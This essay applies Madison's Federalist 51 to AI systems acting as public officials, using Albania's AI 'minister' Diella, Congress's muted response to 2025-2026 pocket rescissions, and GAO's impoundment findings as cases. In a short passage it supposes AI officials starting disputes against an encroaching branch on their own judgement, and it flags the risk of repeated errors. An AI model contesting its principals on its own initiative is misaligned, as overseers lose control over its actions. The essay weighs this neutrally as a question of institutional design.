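# Whether AI officials can defend an institution's powers without personal stakes

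## Madison's argument, and what an AI official would change

The separation of powers divides a government's work among bodies that do not take orders from one another, usually a legislature that makes law and controls spending, an executive that carries out the law, and courts that settle disputes. A power that belongs to one of these branches or offices alone is its prerogative. An encroachment is another branch's attempt to take over that power, or to make it ineffective while leaving it formally in place. Examples include a president spending money that the legislature never approved, or a legislature that stops paying judges because it dislikes their rulings. Constitutions forbid most such conduct in writing, but it has always been difficult to establish who will enforce the prohibition.

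James Madison argued in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788) that a constitution could arrange offices so that officials get what they want for themselves by defending their own branch. Governments now give parts of official work to AI systems, which have no careers, salaries or reputations of the human kind. If a branch's independence depends on what its officials stand to lose, a branch that relies on AI systems may have nobody in it with a reason to defend its powers. Some other motive might lead AI systems to defend them, but much would then depend on where that motive comes from and who can switch it off.

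### The argument of Federalist 51

The essay appeared in New York on 6 February 1788, in a series signed "Publius" that urged New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but the editorial note to *The Federalist No. 51* on the US National Archives' Founders Online favours Madison.

By this point in the series, Madison treats it as established that "exterior provisions", or written limits, do not hold by themselves. A clause may reserve spending to the legislature, but someone still has to act when a president violates it. He therefore asks how the government's internal structure might lead its parts to keep one another in their places.

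Madison argues that each branch needs a will of its own, so the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Followed strictly, this rule would have the people choose legislators, executives and judges through unconnected channels. Madison concedes that this would be difficult and would cost more, and he allows departures from it. A similar rule covers pay, because if the legislature could cut the income of the president or the judges, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal".

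Madison exempts judges from the appointment rule for two reasons. Their work calls for unusual qualifications, so the best method of choosing them is whichever one finds those qualifications, even if another branch does the choosing. They also hold office permanently, which he expects will soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Tenure removes a reason for judges to give way to another branch but doesn't give them a reason to challenge it, and a court can manage without one because other people bring it the cases.

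A legislature or a president cannot wait that way. In the essay's best-known passage, Madison writes that the main protection against one branch gathering up all the powers is to give those who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". He adds that "the interest of the man" must be connected with the constitutional rights of the office. A senator's ambition is not a virtue, but it becomes useful to the public when the senator's own influence rises and falls with the Senate's.

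Madison's argument requires means, a motive and a link between the motive and the office, and any of these can be missing while the others are present. An auditor who wants to expose an unlawful payment but cannot see the accounts lacks the means. Madison describes an official who has the means but may not use them. He doubts that an absolute veto, which seems the natural defence for an executive facing a stronger legislature, would be enough, because on ordinary occasions the executive might lack the firmness to use it. The link can fail when an ambitious legislator's future depends on a party leader in the executive. Such a legislator has the means and a motive but may still give up the legislature's powers, as critics of party loyalty accuse the US Congress of doing.

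### What an AI official lacks

An AI official is an AI system that performs the duties of a public office with some discretion, whether or not the law calls it an officeholder. The term covers a system that decides which bids for a road contract break the rules, but not software that sorts a ministry's mail.

A legislature can give such a system the means to defend an institution's powers. It can pass a statute that opens the accounts to the system, or that makes a payment invalid without the system's approval, much as it would for a human auditor. Going to court is harder because a system with no legal existence of its own would need a person or body to sue on its behalf, but a statute can provide for that too.

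An AI official has no personal stake, at least in any familiar form, in its institution's power. A human official may gain or lose a career, pay, standing or even liberty as that power grows or shrinks. Training still gives a language model dispositions, such as declining certain requests, and instructions give it aims for the task at hand. Both can steer its conduct as a motive would. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems also acquire interests of their own.

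With an AI official, the part of Madison's argument most likely to be missing is the link between the official's motives and the institution. A senator's ambition is tied to the Senate because the senator holds office only there. But one copy of an AI model can draft a legislative committee's subpoena while another copy drafts the ministry's reply, and a general disposition to be useful serves both institutions equally well. Someone has to deliberately commit the model to one institution, and whoever does so can usually reverse it.

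Madison's remark that angels would need no government does not settle whether an AI official without a personal stake would defend its office. Angels have good motives, while such an official only lacks one common kind of bad motive. But Madison does describe setting rival interests against each other as a way of making up for "the defect of better motives". If an AI official could be relied on to defend its office out of something better than self-interest, there would be less need for those rival interests, though Madison's essay gives no guidance on how to check an official's motives.

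Institutional ambition here means a steady disposition to defend and use the powers of one's own institution, whatever feeling or interest lies behind it. The definition is based on conduct because Madison's mechanism depends on conduct. A senator who blocks an unlawful appointment out of vanity protects the Senate just as well as one who acts on principle. Human officials also defend their institutions out of what the legal scholars David Fontana and Aziz Huq call institutional loyalty, a tendency to judge what is right in terms of their own institution's interests. Outsiders cannot cleanly separate this loyalty from careerism. Motives are even harder to identify in AI systems, because nobody has settled whether they feel anything. A definition that required feeling would exclude them before anyone examined their conduct.

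Defining the term by conduct has a drawback, because two officials may behave identically for years and then act differently when their superiors change their minds. The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "steady", and an observer can test whether conduct is steady only by finding out what sustains it.

### Refusing and contesting

Madison's word "resist" covers two different tasks, refusing and contesting. An official refuses when it declines to take part in an encroachment, as when a payments system will not release money the legislature never approved. If the encroachment is going ahead anyway, an official can contest it by acting against it, for example by suing, issuing a subpoena (a binding demand for documents or testimony), reporting the matter to the legislature, or withholding consent that the other side needs.

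Refusal requires little more than not cooperating, and it achieves little if the other branch can find a more compliant official or another route. Contesting takes more work, because someone has to notice the encroachment, judge that it is worth fighting, and keep fighting for months against people who want the fight to end. Withholding consent is a borderline case because it also looks like doing nothing. It counts as contesting when the law requires that consent, since the other branch then cannot proceed without it.

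For AI officials, refusing a request and starting a dispute are very different tasks. A model trained to turn down harmful requests already has a form of refusal. It is much less clear what would make it start a dispute unprompted, or whether anyone should want it to. Madison worried that the veto might be used with too little firmness on ordinary occasions and treacherously abused on extraordinary ones. An AI official that starts disputes on its own judgement raises the same concern, and its errors may also be repeated in every office where a copy of it works.

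### Where the motive could come from

Officials act for a principal, the person or body that can instruct, change or replace them. The useful thing to know about any motive is whether it lasts when the principal would prefer the official not to have it.

An official with a personal stake in an institution's powers tends to stay motivated to defend them, even when ordered not to. Suppose a committee chair can direct money to her district only while the legislature controls spending. If the president tries to take that control, nobody has to order her to object, and an order to keep quiet may well fail.

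A standing mandate is a duty fixed in advance, by law or by training, that the current principal cannot easily change. For example, a statute might oblige an audit system to notify parliament of every payment above the approved budget. A minister who disliked the notices would need a new law to stop them. The mandate's strength depends on who could change it, how quickly, and whether anyone would notice. If a company trained the duty into a model, a minister would find it hard to remove, but the company might be able to remove it fairly easily.

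Live instruction offers the least protection, because the current principal can give and withdraw it at will. It may be an order or a system prompt (the text that an operator gives a language model before it starts work). A finance ministry could instruct its AI system on Monday to flag every contract awarded without competition. The system would then look as zealous as the committee chair, but the ministry could delete the instruction on Tuesday.

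### How far governments use AI

Governments already use a great deal of AI, but it is hard to tell from official counts how much of it exercises discretion. The US Office of Management and Budget published its latest federal inventory in April 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in 2025, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. The uses include text summaries, data analysis, predictive modelling and chatbots. FedScoop, a federal technology news outlet, reported that most entries were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases and that NASA accounted for 425.

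Federal use of AI is clearly growing, though part of the recorded increase reflects better reporting. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted 571 AI uses at eleven agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Some of these uses involve the state's coercive powers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that 170 of the Justice Department's listed uses, more than half, support law enforcement. An inventory entry may be a search tool or something close to a caseworker, so the number of AI officials, as defined above, is unknown.

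### Albania's Diella

Albania's government has given an AI system, Diella, the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet who would oversee public procurement, the state's purchases from private firms. He promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

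The appointment amounts to much less in law. Article 2 of that month's presidential decree, as quoted by AI World, confers nothing on Diella. It makes the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) noted that Diella was not among the sixteen cabinet members President Bajram Begaj approved, and that Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Newsday reported that when journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post.

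On 18 September Rama gave the floor in parliament to a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. The avatar answered the legal objection by saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Llazar Semini (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The avatar also said, "I have no personal ambition or interests either", a line quoted in Global Finance that bears directly on Madison's argument.

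An AI official that wants nothing is hard to bribe. On Madison's account, though, wanting nothing is a defect, because it leaves the official with no reason of its own to stand up to the person who installed it.

The point was theoretical for now. A month after the speech, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions, and Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian information technology specialist, told the broadcaster it was "just a chatbot". Late that October, Rama announced 83 more assistants, one for each member of parliament from his own Socialist Party, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). That plan deserves more attention than the ministerial title because the head of the executive would be supplying aides to legislators whose job includes checking the executive.

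In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained security measures against eight people, including the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that made Diella, Tirana Times (2025) reported. Both officials were put under house arrest. Prosecutors allege that a criminal group fixed the winners of AKSHI contracts in advance and threatened competitors. They have examined 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the Diella contract was not among the suspect tenders and that nobody had been indicted by mid-August 2026. The investigation was still widening in November, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges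 in AKSHI Investigation* (2026).

Whether or not the allegations stand up in court, they are a reminder that personal interests can still influence an office when the official has none. The people who build the AI system, maintain it and write its instructions have financial interests of their own.

Diella's role in procurement was still mostly planned in late 2026. On 17 November Rama presented a new centralised purchasing model. According to the government's account of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he announced that work on the new electronic system was ready to begin. Diella is to supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while humans still make the decisions. A second assistant called "Gjoni" will soon join it, according to the headline of Ina Kokonozi's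 report for the public broadcaster the same day, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

Read strictly, Madison's appointment rule concerns one branch choosing the members of another, so a prime minister who picks ministers does not break it. But Diella fails the rule's purpose, because Rama presents it as a check on executive spending while he, as head of the executive, is responsible for creating it and keeping it running. The agency behind it, AKSHI, reports directly to him, as the journalist Nicole Anliker pointed out in a Swiss newspaper. Diella also fails the purpose of Madison's rule about pay, since the nearest thing an AI official has to a salary is computing power and maintenance, and Diella depends on Rama for both.

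The power to rewrite an official goes further than the power to dismiss one. Rama could dismiss a human procurement minister, but the minister would keep their memories and opinions and could repeat them to a prosecutor. Madison's exception for judges would not solve this problem. Life tenure frees a judge because the judge remains the same person after being appointed. Permanent tenure for Diella would protect a name and an avatar, but AKSHI could still replace the model or the instructions behind them overnight. To have the effect Madison expected, tenure would have to cover the model and its standing instructions, and the authority to change either would have to sit outside the executive.

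No such protection is visible so far. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but IntelliNews found in August 2026 that the government had not yet fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. Without a stake of its own or a published mandate that binds the prime minister, Diella would have to rely on instructions given as it works by the government whose spending it is supposed to watch.

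## Congress: personal stakes without defence of the branch

Members of the US Congress, unlike Diella, have a personal stake in their institution. Their careers, reputations and influence depend on holding a seat there, so Madison's theory should apply to them if it applies to anyone. It predicts that they will resist a president who takes over Congress's powers, whatever the president's party. The American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that the president's party is what matters most. Their article challenged what every American schoolchild learns and, according to NYU Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, caused controversy months before it came out.

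### Why a member's rewards follow policy

Levinson had already questioned Madison's account of officials' motives in *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005). He restated the argument in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), where he grants for the sake of argument that politicians want power above everything else. He still finds no obvious connection between a politician's own power and that of their institution. Representatives gain influence by getting things done for themselves and their voters, and another branch can often do those things for them. A senator who favours an aggressive foreign policy may gladly give the president open-ended authority to fight terrorism, because she gets the policy she wants even though the Senate loses some control over war.

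Giving power away can also help a member win re-election. When Congress lets an agency write the rules for an industry, members can take credit for the benefits and blame the agency for the costs. Levinson thinks motives like this help explain the growth of the executive during and after the New Deal, the expansion of the federal government in the 1930s. Congress voluntarily made this shift of power, which was probably the largest between the two branches since the founding.

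Other scholars had reached similar conclusions. Levinson quotes the political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell, who wrote in 1999 that legislators object to an executive order when it hurts their constituents. For most of them, whether the order also usurps Congress's lawmaking power is "quite beside the point". In *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001), Magill objected to treating a branch as a single actor, because the people and committees inside it have incentives that do not neatly match the institution's.

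### A shared good with private costs

Even members who want Congress to stay powerful may leave its defence to others. All 535 senators and representatives benefit from the spending power, but a member who defends it against a president of the same party takes the political risk alone. The president may endorse a rival in the next primary, or party leaders may withhold a committee post. This is a collective-action problem, in which a group would gain from an effort that no individual in it has enough reason to make.

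Suppose that keeping control of a fund is worth *V* to Congress as a whole, that *N* members share this value equally, and that one member's resistance raises the chance of success by *p*. By resisting, the member gains an expected *pV/N* and loses *c*. Resistance is worthwhile for Congress whenever *pV* is greater than *c*, but it is worthwhile for the member only when *pV/N* is greater than *c*. With 535 members, the expected gain to Congress could be 500 times the member's loss, and each member would still be better off not resisting.

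The president has this problem to a much lesser degree. Levinson points out that a president holds a much larger share of the executive's power than any legislator holds of Congress's, and so will work harder to increase it. Voters also tend to blame presidents when government fails, which pushes presidents to act even where they can do little. Madison expected ambition to counteract ambition, but the president has a stronger personal incentive to expand the executive's power than any of the several hundred members of Congress has to expand the legislature's.

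Some members like what the president is doing with the power. If the president's policy is worth *g* to a member, she loses *g* if resistance succeeds, so she resists only when *p(V/N − g)* is greater than *c*. Once *g* exceeds *V/N*, her share of the branch's power, she would not resist even if *c* were zero. Making oversight easier may therefore lead members to resist if they care about the institution but find defending it too burdensome, but it will not move members who value the policy more than their share of the branch's power.

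### What changes when government is divided

Levinson and Pildes argued that party largely determines whether members of Congress have reason to check the president. Legislators usually share a programme with a president of their own party, and voters tend to reward or punish them together. Under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers, the majority therefore has little reason to check the president and good reasons to help. Under divided government, the opposition controls at least one chamber. Its members can gain at the next election by exposing the president's failures, and they rarely want the president's policies to succeed.

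The best-known confrontations fit this pattern. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings, all when Democrats ran Congress and a Republican was president. The House has impeached presidents four times, and each time the president's opponents controlled it. By contrast, Ronald Reagan sent forces to Grenada and Libya without following the War Powers Resolution, Congress's 1973 law on the use of force, and met little protest from legislators who favoured the operations. They kept quiet about the breach, according to a study that Levinson cites.

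Famous cases are a weak basis for a general rule, though, because people remember confrontations better than quiet years. Levinson describes part of his evidence as "casual empiricism". Systematic counts have given mixed results. The political scientist David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that high-publicity investigations of the executive had been about as common under unified as under divided government since 1946. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz (2008) later used broader data and found that divided government produced more investigations, and more intensive ones, though the size of the effect varied with the period and with how united the parties were. The dependence on party unity fits Levinson and Pildes's theory, since a party has to be united to act as an opposition.

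### The spending disputes of 2025 and 2026

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, while the Trump administration repeatedly challenged Congress's control of spending. These challenges are a good test of the party theory because the US Constitution explicitly gives Congress the spending power, and few powers matter more to an individual legislator.

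One of the administration's methods relied on apportionment, the routine process by which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases appropriated money to agencies in portions. Congress created the process to stop agencies from spending their money too quickly, but *The Power of the Purse III* (Super, 2026) describes how OMB turned it into a means of control. OMB barred agencies from spending appropriated money until it had approved their "spending plans", and it told them to follow budget proposals that Congress had rejected. David Super, a Georgetown law professor and a severe critic of the administration, also argues that its demolition of bodies such as the US Agency for International Development appears to violate section 739 of the year's appropriations act and earlier versions of that section. Section 739 forbids agencies to change a programme's funding to match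 the president's budget request before Congress has enacted the change. Madison did not expect written limits of this kind to hold by themselves.

The administration also used the "pocket rescission". The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president ask Congress to rescind, or cancel, money it has appropriated, and withhold that money for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does nothing, the president has to release the money. But most appropriations expire when the fiscal year ends on 30 September, so a president who sends the request in late summer can withhold the money until it expires, cancelling the spending without Congress acting.

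In 2025 the administration used a pocket rescission to cancel more than $4 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court allowed it in a brief order that did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026). On Friday 25 September 2026 the administration used another to cancel about $810 million for health, education and other programmes, including some $567 million for refugee resettlement. Congress had five days to respond.

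Congress had several ways to respond. It could pass a law restoring the money, although the president could veto it. It could also attach limits to a funding bill that the president needed. The Senate could hold up nominations, and its Budget Committee had been considering a nominee for deputy director of OMB that July. Members could hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and Congress's auditor, the GAO, could sue.

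Republicans had already made it fairly clear how they would vote on the president's cuts. In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $9 billion in funding through the ordinary procedure, and in July Congress agreed, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. Only two Republicans in each chamber voted against the cuts, and no Democrat voted for them. The vote shows how closely views on the president's cuts followed party lines, though it did not involve encroachment, because Congress was using its own power.

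Republicans were less united over the pocket rescission of 2026. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, promised to address "these illegal actions", according to Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026). Lisa Murkowski, another Republican on the committee, said Congress should not simply hope for a good ruling from the courts. But their colleague John Kennedy said on television that Congress ought to cut such spending itself but, "since we're not", he was glad the budget director, Russell Vought, was doing it. Kennedy could get the cuts he wanted without voting for them, which is close to what Levinson's theory would predict.

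On 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year, Senate Democrats proposed a bill to block this pocket rescission and all future ones. They asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop. Ron Johnson, a Republican from Wisconsin, objected, saying that government should spend less and that the Supreme Court would probably have to settle the legal question. The Senate then adjourned until after the midterm elections, as Talking Points Memo's *Republican Senator Greenlights Russ Vought’s Latest Impoundment* reported.

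The Senate therefore never recorded a vote on the bill. Because Johnson objected, no other Republican had to choose publicly between Congress and the president, not even those who had called the cancellation illegal or wrong. Without a vote, nobody can say how many of them would have defended the spending power. Some Republicans may also have doubted that the president was encroaching on that power, since budget experts disagree about whether the 1974 act permits a request so late in the year.

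In 2019 Trump used apportionment to hold back military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine while he pressed the country's president to investigate the Bidens. Democrats had just won the House and impeached him without any Republican votes. The president and the power at issue were the same as in 2025 and 2026, but the response was far stronger under divided government. The comparison is imperfect because the House accused Trump in 2019 of using the aid for personal political gain as well as of withholding it.

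### How far the replies go

Members do sometimes defend the institution, which is one reply to the party theory. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act by 401 votes to 6 in the House and 75 to 0 in the Senate, so nearly every Republican who voted chose to restrict a Republican president, Richard Nixon. Nixon was weeks from resigning, which made him easier to defy, but members would hardly have voted that way unless they thought the spending power was worth keeping. After the Ukraine affair, members of both parties also backed a law requiring OMB to publish its apportionments, though Super reports that OMB defied it for months in Trump's second term.

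The Republicans who objected in 2026 also fit Madison's theory better than its critics might expect. Collins, Murkowski and Mike Rounds, who called the cancellation wrong, all sit on the committee that writes spending bills. A president who can cancel items in those bills takes influence from them personally, so their share of the branch's power is much larger than the equal share in the algebra above. But Kennedy sits on the same committee, and he welcomed the cuts. A larger personal stake seems to make resistance more likely without guaranteeing it, and the three senators' objections did not stop the money from expiring.

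In *The Merits of Faction*, the legal scholar Gregory Elinson offers a reply that depends less on members' loyalty to Congress. He argues that disagreements inside a party can check a president even under unified government. The July 2025 Senate vote came close to showing this, since two more Republican defections would have defeated the cuts. But a faction has this power only when the majority is narrow and the question comes to a vote. In September 2026 the dissenters never got a vote, so party leaders did not have to defeat them.

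Magill replies that the danger is smaller than it looks, because so many officials with different incentives share in governing that they are unlikely to collude to concentrate power in a few hands. The events Super describes challenge that argument. He reports that OMB drew decisions away from the departments and that agencies' lawyers lost much of their say over spending. Departments had often resisted orders that would anger Congress because they needed its money, but they had less reason to do so once OMB controlled that money. Shared power can still become concentrated without collusion if one office controls something that all the others need.

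Party rivalry might also check power in the way Madison expected rivalry between the branches to do. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts that parties can check each other but treats it as a breakdown when members invoke constitutional principles only under the other party's president. The complaint is fair, but a court or a taxpayer may not care why a committee issued a subpoena. A more practical weakness is that party rivalry depends on election results. The Democrats who objected in 2026 were in the minority, so in June they could question Vought about the slow release of funds, as Talking Points Memo's *Vought Claims OMB Won’t Try to Force Congress to Approve More Rescissions* (2026) reported, but they could not compel him to release anything.

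That is about to change, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. CBS News expects investigations and difficult confirmation fights (*What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like*, 2026). Democrats took at least 258 House seats, their largest majority since 1992 (Scripps News, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Overriding a veto in the House takes 290 votes if every member votes, so they would still need up to 32 Republicans to restrict pocket rescissions over Trump's objection. Their best opportunity may be to put the restrictions in a funding bill that would be too damaging for him to veto. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities urged Congress to do this in the 2027 bills (*Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills*, 2026).

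If the new majority fights harder than the old one, that will support the prediction about divided government, but it will not show that Democrats value Congress's powers for their own sake. The next Democratic president with a Democratic Congress would be a better test of that.

### An AI system that works for the majority

A congressional committee could assign an AI system to watch for encroachments. The system might read every apportionment on the day OMB publishes it, compare it with the appropriations act, and draft a subpoena or a blocking bill within minutes. This would greatly reduce the cost of resistance, the *c* in the algebra above, and might help members who want to defend Congress but lack the time or staff. It would not persuade a majority that prefers the president's policy to resist. In September 2026 Democrats had a bill ready before the money expired, so faster drafting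 would not have helped.

A committee's AI system would most naturally take live instructions from the chair, who belongs to the majority party. If the majority did not want a dispute with the president, the chair could tell the system to stop checking apportionments, or never ask it to start. The system would then stay silent whenever the majority did, while working correctly and following its instructions.

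Senator Murkowski owes her seat to voters in Alaska, so her party's leaders can make her life difficult but cannot remove her from the Senate or change her opinions. Members also have different constituencies and ambitions, so in a group of several hundred, a few will usually find it worthwhile to object. If a single model worked under the same instructions in every majority office, there would be no such exceptions.

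The minority party could have its own AI system. In 2026 that system would probably have objected as loudly as the Democrats did, but it would have been equally unable to compel an answer. Levinson and Pildes considered giving the opposition party stronger rights under unified government, and a right to open investigations would make an AI system far more useful to a minority. Somebody would still have to decide to use that right, though, and a minority party will ignore encroachments it likes.

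The committee's own system would look quite different after the majority changes in January 2027. A Democratic chair could instruct it to contest every late rescission, and it might do so tirelessly for two years. An observer who saw only those two years could easily conclude that it had institutional ambition. Observers could not tell whether its conduct was steady until a chair no longer wanted to contest rescissions.

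## The Comptroller General and other officials whose careers do not depend on their branch's power

In 2025, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported several times that the administration was breaking the law by withholding money, even though the Republican majority in Congress did not want a dispute with the president over it. GAO's head, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro, had little left to gain in his career from these reports. He was in the last year of a term that nobody may serve twice, and he had worked for the federal government since 1973, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate and Trump on a collision course*.

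Dodaro defended the spending power, at least on paper, though he had much less of a personal stake in it than most Republican members of Congress, who did not defend it. This suggests that officials can show institutional ambition even when their careers don't depend on their branch's power. But the evidence is weaker because Dodaro never used his strongest power, which was to sue.

### A fifteen-year term and a power to sue

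The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent for one nonrenewable 15-year term, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. Under a 1980 act, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties and both chambers recommends at least three people, and the president typically nominates one of them. This process produced the last three Comptrollers General: Charles Bowsher in 1981, David Walker in 1998 and Dodaro in 2010.

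The president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General. Under title 31 of the US Code, Congress can do so by impeachment or by a joint resolution on a listed ground, such as permanent disability, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive functions to an officer whom it can remove. The case concerned a law that let the Comptroller General set binding budget cuts. The Comptroller General therefore cannot order an agency to release money, but can tell Congress that the agency is breaking the law or ask a court to order the release.

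GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the 1974 act requires the Comptroller General to review every message in which a president proposes to delay or cancel spending, and to tell Congress about any withholding that the president failed to report. If an agency still does not release the money, the Comptroller General may, but does not have to, sue in the federal district court in Washington. Before suing, the Comptroller General must explain the case to Congress and then wait 25 days while Congress is in session. A pocket rescission sent five days before the money expires leaves no time for this wait.

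### What GAO reported

In April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, GAO told Congress that it had 39 open investigations into possible violations of the act, according to Brookings. In June, in its first review of a formal request, GAO (2025) examined 22 cancellations that Trump had proposed through the ordinary procedure and raised no legal objection to any of them.

Other decisions went against him. In July GAO found that the health department had unlawfully withheld money from Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families. Taxpayers for Common Sense reported that from mid-January to mid-April the department paid out only about 65 percent of what it had paid in the same months of 2024. In August GAO reached a similar conclusion about medical research grants, according to Axios (2025). By December 2025 Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, counted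 eight findings of violations in a letter quoted by the impoundment newsletter fedbudgetguy.

Dodaro's term ended that month. As the law requires, he had named an acting successor from within GAO, its chief operating officer, Orice Williams Brown, who had worked there for more than 30 years, according to GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026). GAO kept issuing such findings under her. Trump announced the $810 million pocket rescission on a Friday in September 2026, and by the following Tuesday GAO had told congressional leaders it was illegal, as Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported. In October GAO found that the White House had illegally withheld more than $1 billion for education and health research, according to a Politico report that fedbudgetguy quotes.

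Vought, the budget director, replied to the September letter that GAO bases its legal assessments on "whether Democrats are in the White House". Some of GAO's decisions fit that charge. Of ten recent decisions that GAO lists on its website, four found violations, all under Trump. GAO also found in 2021 that President Biden's pause in building Trump's border wall was a lawful delay, as Taxpayers for Common Sense noted. But three of the six decisions that found no violation also concern Trump's first administration, and Trump has claimed a wider power to withhold money than other recent presidents. GAO also approved all 22 of Trump's requests in June 2025, which a biased auditor would have had little reason to do.

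The findings changed little by themselves. GAO depends on agencies to comply voluntarily, and White House officials say that the opinions of a legislative agency do not bind them.

### Why GAO has not sued

In 2025 a GAO spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, that a lawsuit was a "last resort". GAO had still not sued by late September 2026, according to a Roll Call report quoted by fedbudgetguy. It has sued under the act only once, in 1975, when Comptroller General Elmer Staats went to court over housing money that the Ford administration was withholding. The case ended after the administration released the money.

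The Supreme Court has made GAO's reluctance to sue more important. When aid groups sued over the 2025 pocket rescission, the Court found in a brief order that the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the 1974 act did not allow their suit. Politico read the order as suggesting that only GAO may sue to enforce the act. If so, only the Comptroller General can have the act enforced in court, and may choose not to.

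Others sued over the 2026 pocket rescission. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes suits by a coalition of states, an association of education grantees that stood to lose $24.9 million, and housing groups that stood to lose $56 million. A judge quickly postponed the expiration of the housing funds.

Most of these plaintiffs had money at stake, which fits Madison's view of motives, although their interest was in the grants and not in Congress's powers. They protect the spending power only when a cut hurts someone who has the means to sue and can persuade the courts that the law allows the suit.

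GAO may have had legal reasons not to sue, so its inaction does not show that it held back because its head had nothing personal to gain. U.S. courts generally hear a case only if the disputed conduct has injured the person suing. In 2002 Walker, then Comptroller General, sued Vice President Dick Cheney under a different law for the records of an energy task force. The district court dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* because Walker had suffered no injury of his own, and because Congress had neither subpoenaed the records nor backed the suit. An official without a personal stake may therefore have trouble getting into court, however motivated they are. GAO could also permanently lose its power to sue if it lost a case over impoundment.

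Senator Susan Collins gave another reason in October 2026, when she told reporters that Brown, the acting head, "understandably is wary of suing the administration without direct congressional approval", according to Politico. Brown serves only until the Senate confirms somebody else, so she lacks the protected term that makes Dodaro's case informative. But Dodaro had that protection for nearly all of 2025 and did not sue either.

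GAO carried out the duties the act requires but did not use its optional power to sue. We would expect this if a standing mandate, more than anyone's ambition, drove its conduct. But the legal risks of suing would also produce this pattern, and two years of evidence from one agency is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The fight over the next Comptroller General

On 16 November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy of Vought's at the White House budget office, to lead GAO. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, called it unprecedented to nominate a top official of that office to lead the agency that audits it. Bracken (2026), in *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, reported that the commission of congressional leaders had never met to discuss candidates. Dodaro and Walker wrote in *Fortune*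 that the law requires the commission to send the president a list. It is less clear whether the law requires him to choose from it, since GAO says only that he "typically" does.

A Senate committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7. He told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He might prove independent, as Madison expected of judges with permanent tenure. If he did not, the rules that protected Dodaro from the president would protect Ueland from the Democratic majority that takes over in January. Congress could remove him only by impeachment, or by a resolution that Trump could veto. A long, secure term lets officials keep whatever disposition they bring to the office, so who chose them matters more when they are harder to remove.

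Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, has slowed the nomination. He kept it out of a vote on a group of nominees, according to Heckman's *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026), and refused to let the Senate fast-track it, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (4 December 2026).

Tillis is retiring, which on Madison's account should make him a poorer defender of the Senate, because he will soon have no share in its power. But his party also can't threaten him with a primary challenge, which may matter more. A career can make an official loyal to an institution or to a patron, and an official without one has less reason for either loyalty. Their conduct then depends on what else they care about. Tillis, for example, also objected on policy grounds, faulting Vought for not proving the savings that the administration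 claimed from its cost-cutting drive.

### Loyalty without a career reward

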